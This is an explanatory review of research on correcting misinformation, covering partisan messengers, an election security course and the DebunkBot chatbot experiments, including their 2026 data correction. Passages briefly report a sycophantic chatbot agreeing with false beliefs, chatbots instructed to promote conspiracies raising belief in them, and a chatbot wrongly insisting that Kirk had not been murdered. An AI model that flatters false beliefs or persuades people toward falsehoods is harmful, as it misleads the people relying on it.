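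Even a willing relative may not know enough to help. Nearly all the participants said they were willing to check a suspicious message before forwarding it, but few could describe a recent time they had done so. Checking is hard because many rumours have no visible origin. Participants passed about 50 suspicious messages to the researchers, and only a third contained a link to a news outlet, website or social media page. The researchers found only four people who routinely corrected others: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor.

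Pasquetto and colleagues point out another difficulty. People welcome corrections from those who are close to them and share their views, but these are also the people most likely to have seen the same rumours and found them convincing, so the friends with the best chance of persuading someone may not want to try.

### What a private chatbot could change

A correction may fail because nobody makes it, because it comes without evidence, or because the listener rejects it. In WhatsApp groups, the most common problem seems to be that nobody speaks up. On Twitter, it is often hard to tell what went wrong. Martel and colleagues cite a study in which users ignored 73 per cent of corrections from other users, but someone who doesn't answer may have rejected the correction, quietly accepted it or never seen it.

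Much of what keeps relatives silent does not apply to a chatbot, but the father-in-law has to raise the subject with it, and a man who is satisfied with his cure has little reason to. Altay and colleagues note that few people seek out fact-checks voluntarily. Researchers get around this by recruiting participants and asking them to discuss a belief, so their experiments cannot show how often people would start such a conversation on their own. Even if the father-in-law mentions the cure, a sycophantic chatbot may agree with him.

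A lack of evidence is the easiest of these problems for a chatbot to solve. A cousin with two minutes to spare can send a link, while a chatbot can explain why the cure does not work, ask why it seemed plausible and respond to the answer. But the chatbot's evidence has to be accurate, and a listener who knows little about medicine will struggle to tell whether it is. The cousin could also ask a chatbot for an explanation and post it himself, which would make up for his limited knowledge but still risk a quarrel.

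Rejection is harder to prevent. Even without an audience to embarrass him, the father-in-law may distrust the chatbot, dislike being told he is wrong or care more about the group that shares his belief than about the medical facts. Privacy also removes the pressure that Margolin thought made friends effective, because the father-in-law can't lose a friend's respect by clinging to a hoax. In 2017, before chatbots could hold a long argument, Margolin told Poynter that it was important for a correction to come from people who could have a relationship with the listener, "instead of just some sort of machine". Evidence from Twitter replies cannot settle whether a good argument makes up for the missing relationship.

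A change of mind in a private chat also stays private unless the person tells someone. The father-in-law may stop believing in his cure after talking to a chatbot, but his message recommending it is still in the family group, and the relatives who trusted him won't know he has changed his mind unless he tells them.

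## Corrections from experts and political allies

Friends and relatives can correct only the people they know, and they often keep quiet. Scientists, health agencies and politicians reach a much larger audience and may know more, but on a divisive subject many listeners suspect them of taking sides. Researchers have therefore tested in-group messengers, meaning speakers who share the listener's party, religion, community or other identity. If partisans accept corrections only from allies, a chatbot is at a serious disadvantage because it belongs to no party.

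### The "death panel" rumour

In the summer of 2009, a rumour spread in the United States that President Obama's health care reform would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. Sarah Palin, a former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote of an Obama "death panel", and others adopted the phrase. The bill in fact allowed Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay doctors for voluntary counselling about living wills, pain medication and hospice care. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested corrections of this rumour in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015).

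In May 2010, Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults. A control group read nothing, and the rest read one of four news stories. One story contained only the rumour. Another added a neutral correction that cited the American Medical Association and AARP, a lobby group for older people. The other two repeated the neutral correction and ended with a politician's denial. The Republican senator John Isakson called the claim "nuts" in one, and the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer called it "a blatant lie" in the other. The table shows the percentage in each group who rejected the euthanasia rumour. "Attentive" people, about 55 per cent of the sample, had passed two checks on whether they were reading the instructions.

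| What people read | Everyone | Attentive people | Attentive Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| Rumour only | 45 | 46 | 25 |
| Rumour and neutral correction | 57 | 60 | 39 |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 54 | 60 | 49 |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 58 | 69 | 61 |

In the full sample, the three corrections worked about equally well. Isakson's advantage appeared only among attentive people. Berinsky thinks this is because anyone skimming would miss the name at the end of the story. That is plausible, but even among attentive people the nine-point gap between the two politicians could be chance (p = 0.147). The gap was clearer among attentive Republicans (p = 0.012), though each group had only about 67 of them. When attentive Republicans were asked a second question, which mentioned "death panels" by name, 44 per cent rejected the rumour in each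 case, whichever politician had denied it, according to the *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*.

Isakson's denial seems to have worked mainly on people who might otherwise have been unsure. Among attentive Republicans, 12 per cent said they were unsure about the euthanasia rumour after reading his denial, compared with 32 per cent after reading Blumenauer's. But 27 per cent accepted the rumour after Isakson's denial and 19 per cent after Blumenauer's, so there is no sign that Isakson, the Republican, changed more believers' minds.

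The effect also faded. Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive people again about a week later. Among those who had read Isakson's denial, the share rejecting the rumour had dropped from 68 to 58 per cent, almost the same as the 57 per cent among people who had read no story.

The stories differed in more than the speaker's party. In a follow-up survey, 1,354 people thought the two quotations were equally strong denials, but the Republican version also mentioned that Isakson and two other Republicans had sponsored a similar proposal in the previous Congress. That sponsorship is evidence against the rumour whoever reports it, so it may explain some of Isakson's advantage.

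### Why an unlikely speaker is informative

A Democrat would deny the death panel rumour whether or not it was true. Republicans opposed the reform and stood to gain if voters believed the rumour, so a Republican who denies it probably does so because it is false. An estate agent who says a house needs a new roof is easier to believe for the same reason, since she could lose the sale by admitting it. By the Bayesian formula, a Republican's denial should lower belief in the rumour much more than a Democrat's.

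Berinsky takes this argument from the persuasion literature, including a formal model by the political scientist Randall Calvert. In that model, advice from someone with a known bias is especially informative when it goes against that bias. A decision maker who expects an adviser to support a policy may have good reason to change course if the adviser rejects it.

The argument doesn't depend on liking the speaker, so it should work on opponents as well as allies. Isakson was arguing against his party's interest, but he was an ally only to Republican readers. Yet 86 per cent of attentive Democrats rejected the death panel rumour after his denial, compared with 67 per cent after Blumenauer's (p = 0.024). On the euthanasia question the figures were 85 and 78 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Party loyalty can't explain why Democrats found a Republican at least as convincing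 as one of their own. However, Isakson wasn't entirely disinterested, because he had helped to draft the provision and had his own reasons to defend it.

### Scientists, generals and health agencies

Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs directly compared corrections from political allies and experts on climate change. They gave 1,338 people an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Some read only the article, while others also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The three corrections used almost the same wording, including an identical quotation about how many scientists agree, so any difference in their effects should come from the speaker.

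The scientists' correction moderately increased belief in the scientific consensus. But Republicans and independents responded most to the correction from Republican politicians, as Benegal and Scruggs reported in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), an article for the political science blog The Monkey Cage. The difference was largest on whether climate change is a serious problem, where the Republican correction had up to 15 per cent more influence than the scientists'. Democrats also agreed with climate science more after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat, as the argument from interest predicts.

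Their earlier pilot, with 970 people, shows roughly how large these differences are. Republicans rated their belief in the evidence for climate change from 1 to 10. They averaged 6.4 after the denial alone, 6.5 after a Democratic correction, 7.2 after a correction citing a scientific panel and 7.6 after a Republican one. The 0.4-point gap between the Republican politicians and the panel could be due to chance, because those groups had only 64 and 46 people. The corrections also differed in wording. The pilot is better evidence that Republicans discount Democrats than that they prefer their own politicians to scientists.

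People other than scientists and politicians can also be persuasive messengers. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (2019), Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about the threat climate change poses to either the environment or national security. The appeal could have more impact when it came from Republican leaders or military officials. The experiment tested persuasion, not the correction of a false claim, but it suggests that conservatives might listen to a general about climate change when they would discount a climatologist.

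An expert body may not need an ally's help on a less partisan subject. Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode (2017) showed people a simulated Twitter feed containing a false claim that genetically modified mosquitoes had caused the Zika outbreak. A correction from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, reduced belief in the claim without hurting the agency's credibility. A single correction from an ordinary user did not reduce belief. This conflicts with the finding cited by Altay and colleagues that the World Health Organization and anonymous Facebook users corrected people about equally well, so an agency's name evidently helps only in some settings.

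### When an opponent does the correcting

Diego Reinero and colleagues studied corrections from the opposing party. In three experiments described by Nieman Lab, a total of 1,217 participants read a false tweet, rated how much they believed it, read a tweet correcting it, and then rated the false tweet again. Belief fell by an average of 3.7 points when the correction came from famous politicians such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump, 9.3 points with lesser-known party figures and neutral organisations, and 5.9 points with ordinary Twitter users. These are before-and-after changes, so some of the movement may be ordinary fluctuation.

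In the first experiment, a politician from one party always corrected a politician from the other. The researchers expected people to hold on to their beliefs when an opponent corrected someone from their own side, but on average these participants believed the false tweet slightly less. Over the three experiments, participants responded better to allies and neutral sources than to opponents. Duke, one of the co-authors, writes in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that fact-checks from a person's own side are the most effective.

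Corrections from political opponents were 52 per cent more likely to backfire than corrections from allies. This is a relative increase, so if an ally's corrections backfired 20 per cent of the time, an opponent's would backfire about 30 per cent of the time.

Some of these backfires may be noise. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* found that backfire was most common for claims that people rated inconsistently, and that no claim backfired more after a correction than when people rated it twice without one. Noise alone wouldn't produce more backfires for opponents, but if their corrections also lower belief by less on average, random fluctuation will leave more people above their starting point. The 52 per cent could therefore mean that opponents are less persuasive, not that they make people more stubborn.

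*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) tested warnings from partisan fact-checkers in an experiment with 216 people. The warnings reduced belief in political misinformation and did not backfire.

Reinero and colleagues also report that partisan identity was five times as powerful as corrections. They compared how much more people believed a false tweet from their own side with how much a correction lowered that belief. The correction was a single tweet, so the comparison is a poor measure of how far evidence can move partisans.

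### A course on election security

Many Republicans believe that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, although several investigations found no evidence of it. Most who say so seem to be sincere and not just expressing loyalty to their party, according to survey evidence cited in Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024). Earlier attempts to change these beliefs mostly failed. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which fact-checks of Trump's claims did not raise Republicans' confidence in elections, and another in which debunking specific claims about Arizona's 2022 governor's race did not change people's broader beliefs about fraud.

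Stagnaro and colleagues presented people with far more evidence. Between 1 and 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election, they randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to an online course on either election security or the three branches of government. Both courses had the same format.

The election course had about 24 short modules on topics such as the chain of custody for ballots, voting by non-citizens and Dominion voting machines. Each module had text, pictures and links to sources, and participants could take notes or ask an AI tutor questions. They had to answer a quiz question correctly before moving on, and earned ten cents if they got it right the first time. They also earned money for correct answers on a final test. Participants made $8.85 on average, and the researchers told them that none of their pay depended on their beliefs about elections.

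The table shows how much more confident the election group was than the government group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. "Sceptics" are people who started below the midpoint.

| Confidence in | Everyone, right after | Sceptics, right after | Everyone, two weeks later | Sceptics, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections in general | 9.6 | 14.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| The 2020 election | 10.9 | 15.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

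The immediate effects were large, with d between 0.64 and 0.92. The course also raised confidence in the coming 2024 election by 8.5 points, although the modules never discussed that election. More people dropped out of the election course than the other course (22 against 13). But when the researchers made worst-case assumptions about everyone who left, the effects for the full sample were still 5.6 points for elections in general and 6.6 for 2020.

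Only about a third of the effect remained after two weeks, so "durably" in the title is generous. Stagnaro and colleagues cautiously assumed that anyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original view, which lowers the estimate. But about four in five people took part, so this assumption can't explain most of the decline. Trump's victory in the meantime may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, because confidence rose slightly in the government group too.

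The participants may have been easier to persuade than most sceptical Republicans. Their average confidence in elections began at 51, close to the midpoint, and the researchers had screened out people who did not want to do a long study. But the course also raised confidence in the 2020 election by 14 points among the 64 most politically engaged and knowledgeable participants, who might be expected to resist it.

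### Does identity block evidence?

These experiments could mean that partisans reject inconvenient evidence unless an ally delivers it, or that earlier corrections contained too little evidence to change a belief that people had heard defended for years. The election course is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the first reading. It was not presented as a message from Republicans, yet it worked on Republicans, on a subject central to their party's identity. If identity blocked evidence, people who knew a lot about politics should have been better at finding reasons to dismiss the course, but it changed their minds more than other people's.

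The course may have succeeded because it presented so much evidence. Someone who distrusts elections may have a dozen reasons, so debunking one story about Arizona leaves the others in place, while 24 modules can address most of them. People who scored higher on the final test also gained more confidence, but only in the election group. That fits with learning having changed their minds, although people who were already open to the message might have studied harder.

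However, the researchers never compared a long course with a short one, and the course differed from earlier corrections in several other ways. It paid people to pay attention. It also debunked false claims by Democrats, including the claim that Russia had altered votes in 2016. A Republican might reason that a course biased towards Democrats would not do that, which is another example of the argument from interest. Participants rated their trust in the material at 5.6 out of 7. The course also contained some testimony from Trump's own side, since the final test asked about Rudy Giuliani, Trump's former lawyer, who had conceded in a defamation case that his claims about Georgia election workers were false.

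Much simpler messages can also work. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) describes an experiment in telling people how officials secure elections. According to Scientific American, belief in false statements was 19.5 per cent in the control group and 10.6 per cent among people who read simple explanations. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author, attributes the effect to facts that were new to readers. If he is right, 24 modules may help mainly because they are more likely to include something a person has never heard.

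The results favour a weaker role for identity, where it affects how much weight people give to evidence but doesn't make them ignore it. This would also explain Isakson's advantage, because an unexpected admission by a Republican is itself evidence. None of these experiments varied both the speaker's party and the amount of evidence, so they can't show how much evidence would make up for the lack of an ally. Debunking dialogues about election denial offer another test because they provide plenty of evidence without a partisan messenger.

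### Finding a willing ally

Few political allies will make a correction. Berinsky examined 52 evening news stories about death panels on five US networks between 2009 and 2012, and only 10 per cent included a correction from a Republican. Benegal and Scruggs noted that few Republicans in Congress had challenged the head of the Environmental Protection Agency when he rejected climate science. Speaking up can put a politician's seat at risk. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who called for action on climate change, lost his party's primary in 2010.

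People who criticise their own party are convincing partly because they take a risk by doing so, so it would be hard to recruit many more of them without losing some of the effect. If such criticism became safe and common, listeners would learn less from it. A Republican who says an election's votes were counted correctly must also contradict the party's leader. Reuters (2026) reported an April poll in which solid majorities of Republicans said that election fraud was widespread.

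The right ally also depends on the subject. A Republican senator is useful for correcting a rumour about a Democratic health law, but his party membership means little in a dispute about mosquitoes. Some people need no ally if the facts are clear enough. Grossmann (2026), in *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?*, describes research by Jennifer Gaudette in which election officials raised trust by sharing basic facts, such as the fact that voting machines are not connected to the internet. People could learn to trust the procedures even in places that usually vote for the other party.

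A chatbot can quote a politician who risked losing a primary, even though it faces no such risk itself. Berinsky's participants encountered Isakson only through a short quotation at the end of a news story. A chatbot that knows which party a person supports could look for a similar statement on almost any subject, as long as the quotation is real and the person doesn't see the chatbot as partisan.

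## The DebunkBot experiment and the tests of why it worked

The election course gave every Republican the same modules, regardless of why they doubted the vote. But people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and they can easily dismiss a rebuttal that ignores theirs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that this was why so many attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had failed. Committed believers can often recite a long list of supposed evidence, and few opponents know enough to answer it all. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a detailed reply about almost any theory, so the researchers built one into an online survey and had it argue with believers. The public version of their chatbot is called DebunkBot.

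### How the conversations worked

Participants first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible, then explained what evidence or events had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only people whose belief counted as a conspiracy theory and who rated it at 50 or above, who made up 72 per cent of those who got this far in the first study.

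A randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants then discussed their theory with the chatbot. The researchers had given it each person's theory, reasons and rating, and had instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory. They exchanged three rounds of messages in 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40 per cent had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The researchers told both groups they were talking to an AI. Everyone then rated the original sentence again.

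This design differs from most experiments on human corrections, in which researchers write one correction in advance and show it to everybody. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, called the design a very important advance in method for that reason.

### How far belief fell

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. In that study, 27.4 per cent of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. A second study, with a larger sample and a less leading opening question, found a difference of 12.3 points. Belief in the debunking group fell by about 21 per cent of its starting level in the first study and 19 per cent in the second, hence the widely quoted figure of 20 per cent.

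The standardised effects were 1.15 and 0.79. Both are far above the figures for human corrections of scientific misinformation in Chan and Albarracin's 2025 reply to critics, which were 0.11 for the corrected pooled average and 0.39 for the correction effect alone. Part of the gap arises because leaving out everyone who starts below 50 narrows the spread of starting scores, which inflates d. A change of 12.3 points gives a d of 0.79 only if the standard deviation is about 16. With a standard deviation of 25, d would be about 0.5. That is still impressive for an eight-minute conversation about a belief people already held, since the classic retraction experiments only tried to undo a claim participants had read a few minutes earlier.

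The effect also lasted. Costello and colleagues recontacted participants from the first study after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings right after the conversation. If the 14 per cent who did not complete the follow-up had all gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The election course, by comparison, lost about two-thirds of its effect in two weeks.

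The debunking conversations also somewhat reduced belief in theories the chatbot never discussed. Participants in the first study rated 15 popular conspiracy theories. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In the second study, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with other believers. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it, but few had wanted to in the first place.

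The conversations had less effect on entrenched believers. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, less than half the average in either study, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 11.4. Among those who believed nearly all of the 15 popular theories, the effect was 9.1 points. The conversations also reduced belief in political theories, by 10.6 points among people who thought fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points among people with theories about COVID-19.

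A chatbot could also persuade people by making things up, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true and one misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not significantly lower belief in these real conspiracies, but they accounted for only 1.2 per cent of cases, too few for a precise estimate.

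### The 2026 correction

*Science*, the journal that published the study, issued an expression of concern in June 2026. Such a notice warns readers about possible problems while an investigation continues. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the article's screening rules did not match those in the published analysis code, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Together, these faults made some of the article's numbers hard to reproduce. The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

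According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had brought the problems to the journal themselves the month before. The article also quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Those experiments are more reassuring than the reanalysis because new data can't contain the old dataset's spliced rows.

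Costello, Pennycook and Rand released their final corrected data on 29 September 2026 through Dryad, a public archive. After screening, the first study has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. The total of 2,094 is 96 fewer than the original abstract reported, and 2,044 of these participants rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The main result is still a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent, and the revised abstract still describes an effect that lasts two months and extends to unrelated theories. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may have changed slightly.

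### Taking the treatment apart

The chatbot in the 2024 conversations may have persuaded people with facts, but it was also polite, patient and long-winded, and participants may have thought of it as neutral. To find out which of these mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomly assigned 1,290 conspiracy believers to eight versions of the procedure in *Just the Facts*. Each version changed one feature, and all eight used GPT-4.

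| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing (a close copy of the 2024 dialogue) | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | The chatbot had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The chatbot kept its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
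| Abstracted summary | The sentence they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief first | They rated the theory before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts condition did clearly worse than the baseline. Its chatbot still told people that their theory was false, so it resembled a sympathetic retraction. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported a null effect for this condition. The later analysis found a small but statistically significant fall in belief. Some of that fall may be ordinary drift, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a second experiment among people who chatted about an unrelated subject.

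The no-facts chatbot used analogies and appeals to feeling in place of evidence, and in 91 per cent of its opening messages it asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. If participants found that manipulative, the comparison would overstate how much the missing facts mattered. To check, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the chatbots' opening messages for 16 persuasive tactics. Belief fell further when the message contained more factual rebuttal or cited more sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had little relation to how much belief changed.

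That analysis is only correlational. A theory with a lot of evidence against it gives a chatbot more facts to use, and may also be easier to give up. But the participants' explanations are consistent with it. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those who were unmoved complained of thin evidence, and some thought the AI was biased.

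The other six versions produced similar results, but the experiment could reliably detect a difference from the baseline only if it was at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. Telling people in advance that the AI's goal was to change their minds might easily have reduced the effect by two or three points, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The results do establish that the chatbot could have a substantial effect without seeming neutral or being presented as friendly.

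Trust in AI helps somewhat. Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in new AI technologies on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust added about 2.1 points to the effect. Yet people with low trust (one standard deviation below average) still moved by 10.7 points, whereas distrusted speakers in the retraction experiments often had no effect. The difference fits the Bayesian account, in which evidence can make up for distrust of the speaker. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, suggests that the AI label is not essential, since the dialogues worked even on participants who thought they were talking to a human.

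### How much evidence, and does it need a conversation?

Concise replies cut the AI's text in the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and its factual claims from about 26 to 18. The effect did not shrink, and the model mostly dropped friendly and decorative text while keeping its rebuttals. This complicates the idea that the election course worked because of the quantity of its evidence. A few well-chosen facts may account for most of the effect. Someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landings because the flag appears to wave mainly needs to hear that a horizontal rod held it out, as one of the chatbots explained.

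Nyhan suggested that facts about elections work best when they are new to people. If the same is true of conspiracy theories, people who are used to arguing about their theory should be harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment how many counterarguments they had already met, and the answer made no detectable difference to how much they changed their minds. But the question is crude, because someone may have heard plenty of arguments without hearing the right one. Participants did change their minds less if they said the counterarguments they knew were weak.

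The second experiment, which used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, and 903 participants, also tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the group that had the usual dialogue, and by 11.8 points in a group that received a single message responding to their theory and their reasons, with no chance to reply. After adjusting for the control group and starting levels of belief, the single message had about 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect. The plausible range is 58 to 101 per cent, so the back-and-forth might add a great deal or nothing.

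This is good news for the cousin who posts a chatbot's explanation of why a miracle cure does not work. He could get much of the benefit without persuading anyone to talk to an AI, as long as the explanation addresses what his relative believes and posting it publicly doesn't weaken the effect. The participants read their message in private, as part of a survey.

The experiment leaves open how much the tailoring matters. Even the single message was written for one particular person, and no group read an equally long and well-argued rebuttal meant for somebody else. There is good reason to expect tailoring to help, because believers' reasons vary so much. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues listed the claims participants made in support of each theory. For the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are conspiring to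 replace white Christians with other groups, 60 per cent of the claims came from one person each, so a leaflet covering only the most common claims would leave most of the claims unanswered.

### Breaking news

All these chatbots had the advantage of being trained on many of the rebuttals written over decades to conspiracy theories about events such as the Moon landings and the Kennedy assassination. In the first days after an event, there may be very few rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two recent events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024 and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment began within a week of the shooting.

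Half of the believers discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini. A quarter debated cats versus dogs with it, and the rest read a list of 15 facts about the event with links to news reports. The table gives the effect of the debunking dialogue on people's own theories, in belief points.

| Event | Believers | Compared with the chat about pets | Compared with the list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
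| Attempt on Trump, 2024 | 472 | 7.0 lower | 5.6 lower |
| Murder of Charlie Kirk, 2025 | 1,042 | 7.5 lower | 6.5 lower |

The list of facts lowered belief by only about one point more than a chat about pets did (the difference between the two columns). So facts alone were not enough. They had to address the theory in question or come with an explanation of why they counted against it, and the facts in the list did neither. The list was also quicker to skim than a conversation.

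The chatbot's approach depended on how much was known about the event. Investigators had found almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so in conversations about that shooting, the chatbot rebutted less than it did with older theories. It spent more time pointing out how much was still uncertain, recommending reliable sources and asking people what would change their minds. Belief in a plot fell, but trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting did not rise. Trust did rise by about five points for the Kirk murder, which had a fuller official explanation.

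The effects are about half the size of those for established theories. A shortage of facts may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the effect was hardly any larger for Kirk's killing, where much more was known about the killer and the chatbot argued much as it does about older theories. The participants were also less convinced to begin with, averaging about 64 on the general measures of belief in a plot, so their belief had less room to fall.

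Another risk is that the chatbot may be wrong about recent events. In 34 conversations, it wrongly insisted that Kirk had not been murdered. The near-perfect score from the fact-checker in 2024 applies to well-documented subjects and may not hold for recent news. The method can also promote false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory could raise belief in it.

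The two experiments gave different results on whether the effect spread to other conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found another gunman hiding on his property. Participants who had debated the first attempt with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people, compared with the other participants. But after the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's ability to recognize misinformation on their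 own. A good conversation may make people doubt one theory and perhaps some related ones, but there is little evidence that it teaches them to spot new ones.

### Old prejudices and a disputed election

If identity makes people resist evidence, beliefs tied to prejudice or party should be the hardest to change. Rabb and colleagues recruited 1,224 adults who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory for a report for ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. One group discussed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second talked to the same model about working from home, and a third read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any argument for why.

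The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home. That effect was about the same size as for theories with no link to prejudice. The dialogue also lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the bare statement, so the statement lowered it by a little under four points more than the chat. This is as close as these experiments come to directly comparing a retraction with a debunking dialogue, and the dialogue's effect was more than three times as large. The dialogue had less effect on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall.

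About a month later, 896 of the participants rated their belief again. In the debunking group, average belief had gone from 82 before the conversation to 67 just after it and 70 at the follow-up, so 12 of the 15 points had lasted. But belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime, and the researchers estimated that only 49 per cent of the original effect remained. The effect was less durable than in the 2024 result, and it is hard to say why, because the theories, the model and the method of estimating persistence all differed.

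*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied election denial in two experiments before the 2024 presidential election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in 2020. It tested two kinds of dialogue, and in both the chatbot fact-checked the person's own claim. One kind focused on information about the claim, while the other fitted its arguments to the person's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated chat or a simple statement that the claim was wrong.

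The appeal to values made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because in the experiments with political allies it seemed to help if a message came from the listener's own side. But a chatbot that appeals to conservative values is different from a Republican senator speaking against his party's interest, and framing a fact-check in terms of someone's values adds no evidence.

Belief fell most among the strongest deniers, although people who start higher on a scale also have further to fall. Together with the 10.6-point effect on election theories in 2024, these experiments show that a chatbot can lower belief in election fraud without the election course's paid quizzes or a Republican messenger.

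The dialogue seems to lower belief even among people whose friends and relatives share their theory. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked people how many of their friends and relatives agreed with their theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. That is well below the average of about 13 points, but the researchers found no reliable trend across the full range of agreement. They measured belief minutes after the conversation, before participants had gone back to those friends and relatives.

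### Politeness, paid participants and partial change

Participants in an experiment sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. After a chatbot had contradicted them for eight minutes, participants could guess that they were supposed to change their minds. But if this alone explained the results, the no-facts chatbot should have worked about as well as the others, since it disagreed just as clearly. The people who read that their antisemitic belief was dangerous had an even stronger hint, yet their beliefs barely changed. It also seems unlikely that many participants would still give insincere answers in a survey two months later.

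A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that people may find it awkward to leave their rating unchanged when they can't answer a good argument, but feel no such pressure when they have heard only sentiment. That would produce the same pattern of results without much real change of mind. The single message is some evidence against this, because it worked nearly as well even though participants had nobody to concede to.

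The choice of participants is a more serious limitation. They were mostly Americans who take online surveys for money, and the researchers removed people who wrote carelessly or failed attention checks. However, the participants in *Just the Facts* did not know when they signed up that the study concerned conspiracy theories, so they had not volunteered to have their minds changed. The 2024 method also worked on a less attentive panel from a company called Lucid, with an effect of 11.0 points. Still, someone who fills in online surveys is probably easier to persuade than someone who organises rallies about a stolen election.

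People also left the debunking conversations more often than the alternatives. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, compared with three from the chat about pets and none from the list of facts, although the dialogue group was only about twice as large as either of the others. The main results held when the researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged. That supports the estimated effect, but people outside an experiment aren't paid to stay, and Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

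Most people who stay don't give up their theory. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23 per cent of those who had started above the midpoint finished below it. The sentence people rated often included their own evidence, so they could lower the rating just to admit that one piece of evidence was bad. The abstracted-summary version of the procedure rules this out as the main explanation for the drop, since belief fell by 13.3 points when the sentence contained only the theory.

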